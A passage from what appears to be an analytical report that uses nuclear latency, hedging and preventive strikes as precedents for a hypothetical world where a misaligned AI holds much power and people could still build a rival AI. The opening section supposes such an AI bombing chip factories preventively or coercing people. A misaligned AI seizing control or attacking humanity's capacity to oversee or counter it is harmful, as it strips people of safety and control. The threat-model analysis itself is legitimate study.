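# Nuclear latency and preventive strikes as precedents for humanity's capacity to build rival AI

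## The comparison and its basic terms

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having built any. About thirty states have had that ability at some point since the 1940s. Some seem to have gained protection from it, because an attacker had to consider that they might build a bomb in response. Others suffered air strikes or an invasion because of it. Their history bears on a situation that has no precedent in artificial intelligence (AI), in which people have lost part of their control to a hostile AI system but can still build another AI.

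Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, has gained a great deal of power. It might run much of the world's computing and some industry and weapons, but it has not won outright. People survive in large numbers, and they still have some chips and chip factories, power stations, training data, stored model files, and engineers who know how to put these together. These means make up what this report calls latent AI-building capacity. People could use them to build a rival AI, a new system to compete with the first or oppose it, but they have not yet done so.

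That unused ability might make the misaligned AI careful. A rival of similar strength could take much of what it holds, and people would be most willing to accept the expense and danger of building one if they had little left to lose. The AI would then have a reason to leave them alone, or even to bargain with them. But the same ability also gives it a reason to strike first. A half-finished data centre is easier to destroy than a working rival that can defend itself, so if the AI expects people to build a rival eventually, however it treats them in the meantime, waiting makes stopping them harder.

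Reasoning about the AI alone does not settle which of these two considerations would prevail. Adversaries of states with latent nuclear programmes have faced both, and the outcomes of those cases are known.

### Why bomb material is the hard part

Building a nuclear weapon takes three steps. A state must obtain fissile material, make a weapon from it, and fit the weapon to a missile or an aircraft. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), a study of states that could build the bomb but stopped short of it, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann regards obtaining this material as by far the most difficult step.

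The timelines support him. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the chapter that sets out the book's theory, states have taken about six years on average to show that they could make any fissile material, and ten to make significant quantities. Eighteen countries pursued centrifuges, a popular choice in recent decades, and seven mastered them, taking an average of fifteen years to reach a large plant, though Iran took twenty-one. In June 1958 the CIA judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only unarmed states that could have a bomb within five years, based on their access to fissile material rather than their industry in general. The United States fits less well. It had made little progress on bomb material when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but it had a deliverable weapon by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised state might now build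 one in under a year if it put the bomb before everything else.

The material can be made in two ways. The first is enrichment. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, an isotope that cannot sustain the reaction a bomb needs. About 0.7% is the lighter uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share. In a modern plant, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, fast-rotating cylinders that push the heavier molecules slightly outward. One machine separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 4%, while weapon designers want about 90%.

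Uranium at 60% is much more than two-thirds of the way to the 90% used in a bomb. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the others, which leaves 7 in 175. To reach 60%, it removes roughly 163 more, which leaves 7 in about 12. It then removes another four to reach 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of leftover, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each, the work required is

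SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

Applied to one kilogram of 90% uranium, made in three stages, the formula gives these figures:

| Stage | Feed | Product | Leftover | Work (SWU) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 4% | 284 kg | 31.5 kg | 252 kg at 0.3% | 166 | 75% |
| 4% to 60% | 31.5 kg | 1.75 kg | 29.8 kg at 0.7% | 53 | 24% |
| 60% to 90% | 1.75 kg | 1 kg | 0.75 kg at 20% | 2.2 | 1% |

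Making ordinary reactor fuel takes three-quarters of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade, and a state that has uranium enriched to 60% has done about 99% of that work. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, but they don't vary enough to matter.

The second route uses plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reactor alone is not enough, because a state must also reprocess the spent fuel, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically. With a stock of separated plutonium, a state could make weapons within weeks, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group that Fuhrmann cites. This is why the United States has often encouraged the sale of reactors abroad while working hard to keep enrichment and reprocessing plants from spreading.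 Such plants are usually called sensitive nuclear technology, and they are a concern because the same plant can supply a power station or a weapons program.

### Breakout time and what inspectors do

Breakout time is how long a latent state would need to make enough material for one bomb. On the uranium route, it is roughly the separative work still to be done divided by the work the plant can do in a year. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of 90% uranium and the plant has a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would have to do about 5,540 SWU, which would take about thirteen months. Starting from uranium already enriched to 4%, it would need a little over three months. Starting from 60%, it would need only 56 SWU, or four days. The plant is the same in all three cases, so the large difference in time comes from the material already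 in stock. In practice, operators would also lose time rearranging the cascades, and a cautious government might want material for more than one weapon before revealing its intentions.

Building a usable weapon takes longer than the breakout time, because the state still has to turn the gas into metal, shape it, build the explosive assembly around it and find a way to deliver it. Outsiders can only guess at how long this would take. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan, whose civilian industry includes both enrichment and reprocessing, could build a crude device in less than a year. Some other analysts have estimated under six months, and others two years.

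None of this is illegal in itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons but preserves their right to civilian nuclear energy, including enrichment. The Singapore research school RSIS (2026) names Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as states that enrich uranium on these terms with no intention of building weapons. In return for this right, members declare their nuclear material and plants and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors mainly check whether material has gone missing. They weigh and sample the material, check cameras and seals left on earlier visits, and compare their findings with the state's records.

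Inspectors cannot stop a government that decides to build a weapon. They report to the agency's board, which can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, and any further action is up to other states. A short breakout time reduces the warning that inspections provide, since a state might produce enough material for a weapon between visits. Undeclared plants are even harder to detect, and national intelligence services have sometimes found them before inspectors did. The United States had known about Iran's enrichment plant near Qom for three years before making it public in September 2009.

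### Latency, hedging and recessed deterrence

Latency refers to what a state can do, whatever it intends. A country may acquire an enrichment plant because it wants cheap and secure fuel for its reactors. Hedging means deliberately keeping open the option to build weapons without taking it. Spain hedged in the 1970s. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) recounts that in 1973 the Spanish government showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study which concluded that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as both a request for more protection and a threat.

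Fuhrmann uses three conditions to distinguish racing for a bomb from hedging. By his definition, a country has a dedicated weapons programme when its political leadership has decided to develop the bomb, the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to turn back. Anything less is a restrained programme, even if the country explores the nuclear option. A historian with access to the archives can apply this definition, but a foreign government watching at the time will find it harder, and much of the danger in latency comes from that difficulty. A hedger and a racer may need the same centrifuges, and the leadership can hide, postpone or reverse the decision that separates them.

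Recessed deterrence is closer to an actual arsenal. A state with a recessed deterrent could assemble nuclear weapons but keeps them unassembled. If it decided to build a bomb, it would already have the material and would only need to put the parts together. India before its 1998 nuclear tests is the usual example. Israel does not belong in this category. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but other governments have treated it as a nuclear power for decades, and Fuhrmann counts it as armed from 1967.

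A state without a bomb yet can try to use its position by threatening to build weapons, threatening to build and use them during a war, or leaving others unsure whether it already has one. All three strategies rely on the adversary looking some way ahead, as does the decision to attack such a state before it gets closer to a bomb.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who seems about to strike. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking, but the case for the strike was that Egypt might attack within days.

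A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger expected later. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes its aim as beating back a rival's rising power. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because of what Iraq might be able to do some years later. At the time, Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had not yet started up.

A government that expects an assault tomorrow has little to gain by holding back, but a preventive attacker could wait, so it has to weigh a certain war now against a possible and perhaps worse one later. It may be wrong about the other side's intentions, and its attack may bring about the programme it was supposed to stop. A misaligned AI that destroyed chip factories to keep people from building a rival would also be making a preventive attack, and would face the same uncertainties.

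### How many states have been latent

The answer depends on where latency begins. Fuhrmann, working with research assistants and nuclear engineers, identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratory benches to commercial plants. Sverre Lodgaard breaks down the 33 countries in his review of the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*. Thirteen reached partial latency, meaning they could make fissile material only in gram quantities in a laboratory. Ten reached full latency, meaning they could make enough for at least one bomb. The other ten went on to build nuclear weapons. This last group matches today's nine nuclear powers plus South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

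Other counts are similar. In *Almost nuclear*, an earlier version of the data, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, with the same number going on to arm. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states as latent because they had a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. They describe these 32 as "beyond" the ten states that built weapons, which would make 42 in all, but the other two totals suggest that the 32 include the ten.

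Twenty-three countries have been able to make some bomb material but have never built a bomb. Only ten of them could have made enough for one. The smaller figure is more useful here because, in Fuhrmann's analysis, laboratory work helps a state deter others, but far less than a large plant does. One can also count the years that the nuclear powers spent on the threshold of building a bomb. Even then, there are so few cases that a handful can sway any conclusion.

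Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely than others to become targets in military disputes. Yet Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a database he compiled with Sarah Kreps, which lists eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. Both findings can be true, because a capability can deter most potential attackers but provoke a determined few. Japan has run enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades, and no one has bombed them. Iran, which also had a large enrichment programme and no bomb, came under attack in 2025 and again in 2026. Since both states had the capability, whether it protected them must have depended on other conditions.

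## How a weapon not yet built can deter

Matthew Fuhrmann tries to identify those conditions in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. He begins with deterrence in general, in which a defender tries to dissuade a challenger from an attack or other unwelcome move, and then asks what changes when the defender has not yet built the weapon.

### What any deterrent threat needs

A threat can deter only if the defender can hurt the challenger or spoil its plans, and there is some chance that it would. The chance can be small if the harm is very large. Fuhrmann, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, adds a requirement that theorists often leave unstated. The defender must also offer assurance, a believable promise that the harm will not follow if the challenger holds back. For example, an order to stop or be shot works only on someone who expects not to be shot after stopping.

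A simple inequality shows how these requirements fit together. Let B be what the challenger would gain by attacking, after subtracting the ordinary costs of fighting, and let C be the cost to it of the threatened punishment. Let p be the probability that it suffers this punishment if it attacks, and q the probability that it suffers the same harm even if it holds back. Deterrence holds when

B < (p − q) × C.

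Suppose C is 100 and the challenger thinks the defender is 80% likely to carry out the threat after an attack. If the harm is 10% likely without an attack, attacking raises the expected harm by 70. If it is 70% likely without an attack, attacking raises the expected harm by only 10, even though the threat is just as believable. And if an attack would cut the danger from 70% to 30%, the right-hand side becomes minus 40, so the danger is now a reason to attack.

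A state that already has nuclear weapons seldom has trouble convincing rivals that it will spare them if they comply. If Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons should the United States seize Kaliningrad, Americans would not expect a nuclear attack if they left Kaliningrad alone. A state that threatens to build weapons has a harder time, because its rivals may suspect that it will build them anyway.

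### Three ways to use a missing weapon

On 11 March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had research reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium at its institute in Vinča, near Belgrade. Kukoč added that whether Yugoslavia had to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". This implied an assurance that it would not build one if others left it in peace.

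Fuhrmann calls this strategy deterrence by proliferation. The punishment is that the challenger will have to live with another nuclear power, which can harm the challenger even if the new weapons are never used. Invading the country or overthrowing its government becomes much riskier, the new nuclear power may take more risks of its own, and its weapons could go off by accident. The leader who provoked the buildup may also suffer politically at home. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama blamed George W. Bush's policies for the growth of North Korea's arsenal.

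Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, but it isn't clear that anyone intended to, so this is little evidence of deterrence. A similar threat by Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, is a harder test. In 1961 he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel built them anyway, and Egypt never did. Egypt had no enrichment or reprocessing plant at the time, so Israel had little reason to think that Nasser could carry out his threat.

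In deterrence by delayed attack, the latent state goes further and threatens to build at least one weapon after a conflict has started and then use it. This is possible because governments tend to consider using nuclear weapons only when a war drags on or goes badly. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before President Nixon made the first serious attempt to exploit the American nuclear arsenal in the war, with a nuclear alert in October 1969. A gap of that length would give many latent states time to build a bomb. Fuhrmann's main example is Japan, whose neighbours know that it has no nuclear weapons but could make one fairly soon.

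Deterrence by doubt, as the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have called this strategy, depends on the challenger not knowing whether a weapon already exists. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to produce a crude bomb by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, worried that Iraq might already have one and use it on his troops as they crossed the desert. Fuhrmann uses the case to illustrate how doubt might work, but it is poor evidence that doubt does work, because the coalition launched its ground offensive anyway, on 24 February 1991, and had freed Kuwait four days later.

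| Strategy | What the latent state threatens | When the harm would come | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | To build and keep nuclear weapons | After a delay | Yugoslavia, 1977 | Rivals may expect the weapons anyway |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | To build a weapon during the conflict and use it | After a delay | Japan | The war may be over first |
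| Deterrence by doubt | To use a weapon that may already exist | Perhaps at once | Iraq, 1990–91 | Suspicion can bring on an attack |

Governments can combine these strategies without stating a threat. Openly threatening to build or use nuclear weapons harms a country's diplomatic relations, so many governments prefer to let others infer the threat from their nuclear plants.

### Delay, cost and provocation

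Much of the difficulty comes from delay. A leader considering bombing a neighbour will naturally ask whether the attack could start a large war, but he may not ask whether the neighbour will have nuclear weapons two years later. A threat he has not thought of cannot restrain him. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British Ministry of Defence, wrote in 2007 that deterrence of this kind assumed a worldwide, far-sighted wisdom that it would be imprudent to count on.

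A challenger who sees that the defender might build a bomb in response may still expect to escape that danger. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month. To deter such a quick conquest, a state would have to finish a bomb within days, which Fuhrmann thinks is probably impossible for any state without nuclear weapons today. Even an attacker who expects to take four years to win has no reason to fear nuclear retaliation if the defender is five years from a weapon. Without conquering the defender, the attacker could bomb its nuclear facilities, or use sanctions and offers of aid to persuade it not to build weapons after the fighting stops.

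Even certain punishment deters less when it comes late. If a leader discounts the future at 10% a year, a harm of 100 that arrives in five years counts as about 62 today, and the leader may be out of office by then. The United States helped Iran's nuclear programme from the 1950s until the revolution of 1979, although American officials recognised the long-term risk. Fuhrmann thinks discounting most weakens deterrence by proliferation, where the punishment is modest to begin with. A nuclear strike on a city would be terrible enough to deter most attacks even if it came a year later.

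Carrying out the threat would also hurt the latent state, which makes the threat harder to believe. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A small arsenal would cost far less, but its owner could expect sanctions and the anger of allies whose protection it may need. Once a state has built its weapons, it can no longer threaten to build them, and only South Africa has ever built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt relies on a more extreme threat, that the state would use a nuclear weapon in war.

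The threat can also provoke what it is supposed to prevent. A rival that expects a latent state to arm may attack first, as Schelling warned in 1962. It may also start a conflict over something unrelated, such as a disputed border, because it expects to bargain from a weaker position later. If both rivals are latent, each may rush to build a bomb for fear that the other will build one first. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a race a "mobilization war".

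### Plants, stakes and restraint

Fuhrmann thinks a latent state can reduce these problems but not remove them. All three strategies require that the state have an enrichment or reprocessing plant its rivals know about, and that the dispute involve something it cares about a great deal. Deterrence by proliferation also requires restraint, meaning visible conduct that shows the state will not build weapons unless provoked.

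A plant that produces fissile material shortens the time a country needs to build a bomb. It also makes other governments consider that the country might build one. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a weapon in about the same time, and Belgium might have been quicker. Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material, while Belgium had shut its reprocessing plant in 1974. Foreign officials worried about an Argentine bomb, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that they considered a Belgian one. North Korean officials seem to have understood this effect before their country's first nuclear test in 2006. Fuhrmann recounts that they showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a glass jar of plutonium metal and told his group that it had now seen North Korea's deterrent.

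Building such a plant is also better evidence of resolve than a speech, because it costs money and may anger powerful allies. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador advised Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea gave up the purchase. A government that persists under such pressure probably wants the option of a bomb.

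Finally, a mature programme is harder to destroy. Brazil has nine sensitive fuel-cycle facilities and six reactors spread over four states, and an attacker who missed one important site might achieve little. Centrifuges are easy to move and hide. An Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. Bombing a working plant might spread radioactive material, and surviving engineers could rebuild it. Fuhrmann concludes that such programmes are less tempting targets. The attacks on Iran since he wrote suggest that this protection has limits, at least against an attacker who would settle for a few years' delay.

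High stakes make the threat to build a weapon believable because they give the defender a reason to accept the drawbacks. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody would have believed a Japanese threat to build a bomb in response. But states have sought nuclear weapons after facing serious danger. China began its push for them after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and India approved work on nuclear explosives after losing a border war to China in 1962 and seeing China test a bomb in 1964.

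Officials may overestimate the effect, however. In May 1982, during the Falklands war, US National Security Council staff warned in a memorandum that a humiliating defeat would "virtually" guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapon. Britain won in June, and Argentina never built one. The memorandum shows that American officials took the danger of provoking a bomb seriously, but the danger did not stop Britain, which was doing the fighting. Under Fuhrmann's theory, the threat should have been weak anyway, because Argentina had not yet announced that it could enrich uranium and was fighting over distant islands.

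In the earlier arithmetic, restraint lowers q, the probability that the bomb will come anyway, and so widens the gap between p and q. A latent state can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, avoid work on nuclear explosives, which have no civilian use, and refrain from preparing a test site. If these steps convince its rivals, they have less reason to attack. They also have something to lose, because an attack would turn an unarmed neighbour into an armed one.

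But the same conduct weakens deterrence by doubt. The more convincingly a government shows that it is not making weapons, the surer its rivals can be that it has none today, which is useful to them if they are planning a short war. If a government instead races for a bomb, its enemies may hesitate because it might already have one, but it can no longer deter them by offering to stay unarmed. If they become confident that it hasn't finished, they have a strong reason to strike before it does. Fuhrmann describes this course as high in both risk and reward.

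A latent state cannot get the full benefit of all three strategies at once. If it shows restraint, it can rely on deterrence by proliferation and perhaps on delayed attack. Otherwise it has to rely on delayed attack and doubt, and it runs a higher risk of being attacked.

Some rivals will not respond to restraint. North Korea probably knew that testing a weapon would increase South Korea's interest in having one. It tested anyway because it was more worried about the United States, and no South Korean promise could change that.

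A difficulty with the theory is that it predicts failure more firmly than success. Fuhrmann expects latent deterrence to fail unless the state has a sensitive plant and the stakes are high. Even then, he says only that it may work, and he expects the benefits to be small and unreliable. This is probably a fair description of the world, but it means a single attack on a restrained latent state would not refute the theory.

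### Schell and the sceptics

The idea that a state might deter attack with weapons it does not have predates this theory and began as a plan for disarmament. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to make new ones. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, so a war would end the same way as before, only a little later. Schell called this weaponless deterrence. He compared statesmen in such a world to chess players experienced enough to call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. The plan's main attraction was that no warheads would be ready to go off because of an accident or a false alarm.

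Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought it would be dangerous for states to give up finished nuclear weapons and rely on their ability to build them. He expected states to hurry to rearm at the first sign of trouble, because whoever finished first would briefly be superior and might exploit it. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Both men believed that finished weapons had helped keep the peace and did not want to trade them for something less reliable.

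Fuhrmann points out that much of this argument concerns a world in which nobody has assembled weapons, which has not been the case since 1945. Waltz's main objection is that if all the nuclear powers had disarmed, the first to rearm might dominate the rest. A latent state that builds a bomb today would not gain a similar advantage over the nine states that already have them, although it may still alarm an unarmed neighbour. Even if latent forces deter less well than real ones, they may still deter to some extent.

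The sceptics also objected that a state may lose a war before it can arm, and this objection still applies. Fuhrmann accepts it, and said in a talk in December 2024 that latency would help against an invasion like the American one of Iraq in 2003 only if the state was within days of a bomb. He thinks many governments face lesser dangers, for which latency might be enough. That seems right, but it means that latency protects governments least against invasion, the worst danger they can face.

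### The statistical tests

Schell and Waltz had to argue about a hypothetical world, but researchers can measure the effect of latency in the real one. Their results so far conflict.

Fuhrmann and Tkach used data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, which recorded whether one state started a militarised dispute (including threats and displays of force as well as fighting) with the other in a given year. They added latency to an existing statistical model of such disputes, counting a target as latent if it had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size. With the other variables held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute. The association remained after they accounted for whether the target was actively pursuing a bomb. Disputes are rare for any given pair of states in any given year, so this is a large proportional difference in a small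 risk. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their findings far from definitive.

Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, writing in their abstract that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They tested whether latency works as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or whether it mainly attracts sanctions and preventive strikes. They found no significant relationship between being latent and being a target in violent disputes. Latent states were no better at getting their way through threats, and they were more likely to come under American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

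Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Latency could discourage governments from issuing threats or moving troops without stopping the few that are determined to fight, in which case it would reduce disputes in general but not violent ones. Study design also matters. Other political scientists later used Fuhrmann and Tkach's latency data to study single countries instead of pairs, recording whether anyone started a dispute with each country in each year from 1939 to 2004. They found no significant effect of latency on the risk of being targeted.

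Fuhrmann's later work suggests another explanation, that an average over all latent states mixes two opposite effects. He studied pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010, and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. He used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how a pair changed after one state became latent with how similar pairs changed when neither did. If the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12% more similar and stayed so for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32% less similar.

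Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises and deterred their rivals from building nuclear weapons. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack. A study that pooled both kinds of state could find that latency helps, hurts or has no effect, depending on how many of each it included.

These estimates don't settle whether latency protects a state. Rivals that vote more alike at the United Nations may be getting on better, but that doesn't show that one has decided not to bomb the other. Restraint is also hard to measure. Fuhrmann had to classify programmes by what the latent state was doing, although the theory depends on what its rivals believed. He acknowledges that countries often see the same programme differently, and that officials within one government may disagree about it,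 so he gives more weight to his twenty case studies than to the statistics.

All of this research also has a selection problem, because states do not acquire enrichment plants at random. Many latent states have been rich and under American protection, and would probably have suffered few attacks even without the plants, which makes latency look safer than it is. Other states sought the technology because they already had dangerous enemies, which makes latency look more dangerous than it is. Statistical models can adjust for wealth, alliances and past conflict, but not easily for a government's private fears.

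Danger also affects which states are counted as latent. Fuhrmann and Tkach stop counting a country as latent once it has built a bomb, so the group loses frightened states that go on to arm and keeps those that feel safe enough to wait. If an air strike destroys a state's only facility before it can produce any bomb material, that state never enters the group. The strike is then counted as an attack on a non-latent state, even though the prospect of latency may have caused it. Both effects make the safety record of the latent group look better than it should.

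Comparing changes over time controls for constant differences between countries, such as geography, but not for other changes that happen at the same time. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and an elected president replaced its military government in December. If its relations with Brazil then improved, the change of government may be the reason, rather than the new enrichment plant. Better relations may also cause restraint, since a government that feels less threatened has less reason to race for a bomb.

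Comparing programmes that showed restraint with those that raced is therefore more informative than any single average, but the difference between them is an association that needs support from particular cases.

### Latency as something to trade

A state that deters wants others to leave things as they are, but some latent states have also wanted concessions. They have offered to limit their nuclear programmes in return for aid, an end to sanctions or a stronger promise of protection. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state can have too little or too much nuclear capability for this kind of bargaining.

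A government that is decades from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one, so nobody will offer it concessions to stop. As its capability grows, the threat becomes more believable, but the promise to stop becomes less so. Once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others begin to think that it will arm whatever they offer. Volpe places the best bargaining position in a "sweet spot" between these extremes, where both the threat and the promise are plausible.

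The earlier inequality gives the same result if p is now the probability that the state will arm when others refuse its demand, and q the probability that it will arm even when they agree. Both are close to zero when the state has very little capability, and close to one when it has a great deal and no convincing restraint. Others have a reason to concede only when p is much larger than q, which is most likely at intermediate levels of capability.

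A finding in *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) fits the lower part of this range. In data on diplomatic events, states with openly declared, laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants received more cooperative overtures from the United States. Washington may have been trying to secure restraint while that was still easy. Or it may have been friendlier with the kind of state that declares its plants.

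Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree mainly about states with the most nuclear latency. Fuhrmann thinks even a state with advanced plants can persuade others it won't build a bomb, by keeping to its treaty commitments and avoiding work on weapons. Volpe accepts that agreements can signal restraint, but thinks a believable signal requires too great a sacrifice once the state has produced fissile material.

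The experience of American allies gives Fuhrmann some support. According to Fuhrmann, the United States strengthened its commitment to defend them and sent more troops to their territory as their latent capabilities matured, so their bargaining power apparently did not collapse. But these allies were asking for protection, and a state with American troops on its soil has less need of a bomb, so getting what they wanted made their promise not to build one easier to believe. An adversary of the United States has no such advantage, so Volpe's upper limit may apply to adversaries much sooner than to allies.

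Libya made a trade of this kind in 2003. By then it had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but it had no working enrichment plant. That December, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya in 2004.

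Volpe places Libya near the bottom of the range in which a nuclear programme is useful for bargaining. Its threat to build a weapon was weak, and it was also trying to end its isolation over terrorism, so the programme does not fully explain the concessions it won. However, its promise to stop was unusually easy to believe, because the other side could fly the programme's equipment out of the country.

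Libya received much weaker promises in return, with no guarantee that outside powers would leave its government in place. In March 2011, during an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, a coalition led by the United States, Britain and France began bombing his forces without having to fear nuclear retaliation. Rebels killed him in October.

Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi. The war lasted about seven months, so on Fuhrmann's reasoning Libya would have needed a bomb, or the ability to finish one, within that time. A preventive strike might have stopped it before it got that far. Libya had moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 because it feared one. But the case does show that a state that trades away its latency also gives up its means of holding the other side to the bargain. A latent state has to reassure its rival for deterrence to work, but in a trade it also needs reassurance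 from the rival, which is hard to get from a stronger power once the equipment is gone. North Korea, which had already tested two nuclear devices, said publicly within days of the first air strikes that Libya had been wrong to disarm.

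## Japan and India: capability held back and not attacked

Japan has for decades had much more nuclear capability than Libya ever traded away, and nobody has attacked it. India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974 and became an open nuclear power with its tests in 1998, and nobody bombed its plants in the twenty-four years between. Their safety alone doesn't show that latency protects a state, because a country can be safe for many reasons. Evidence of deterrence requires an adversary that wanted to attack and held back because of a bomb that did not yet exist.

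### What Japan could build

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 34.5 tonnes was abroad, with 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, where Japanese utilities had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. Japan could not count on getting that plutonium back quickly. The other 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock would be enough for more than 1,200.

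Most of Japan's separated plutonium is in powder mixed with uranium, and much of the rest is in finished reactor fuel, neither of which a weapon designer would choose. Chemists would have to separate the plutonium again, although this is far easier than reprocessing spent fuel because the mixture is not intensely radioactive. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile isotopes, compared with more than 90% in material made for weapons. Samuels and Schoff (2013), in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, expect this isotopic mix to cause difficulties and delay, but they cite the US Department of Energy's judgement that such plutonium can produce reliable weapons.

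Japan's two main fuel plants are at Rokkasho, a village in the north of its largest island. The reprocessing plant is still unfinished more than thirty years after construction began, and its completion has been delayed repeatedly, according to a Japan Times article reposted in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Japan separated no new plutonium in 2025 and used none in its reactors. Its total plutonium stock is almost the same as the 44.3 tonnes it had at the end of 2011.

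The enrichment plant may matter more, because Samuels and Schoff think Japan would be more likely to use highly enriched uranium. Its operator restarted production in 2023 after several years' pause. Once its operators had rearranged the cascades, a plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, small for a commercial plant, could make enough bomb material from natural uranium for one weapon in about three weeks.

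Getting bomb material is therefore not the hard part for Japan, although it is for most states, and estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb depend mostly on the later steps. *Japan's Nuclear Options* (Kerr, 2007) quotes a 1999 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could do it within a year. Japanese government experts gave a longer estimate in a secret study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun described in December 2006. They estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen and hundreds of engineers, according to AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006). According to a summary by the American specialist Lewis (2006), they thought it unrealistic to expand the enrichment plant and impossible to use spent fuel from ordinary power reactors. They recommended making plutonium in a graphite-moderated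 reactor, which Japan would have had to build. The government's spokesman denied that the document existed, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead*.

Samuels and Schoff found that estimates of how long Japan would need to build nuclear weapons range from six months or less to at least a decade. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. The government experts had in mind a warhead small enough for a missile. A crude device made from plutonium already in stock would take less time, and a force able to survive a first strike would take much more. Japan has experience with solid-fuel rockets, and its scientists work on shaped explosives and on the behaviour of metals under shock. But it lacks a command system for nuclear forces, a safe place to test and expertise in warhead design.

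### Restraint, and some doubts about it

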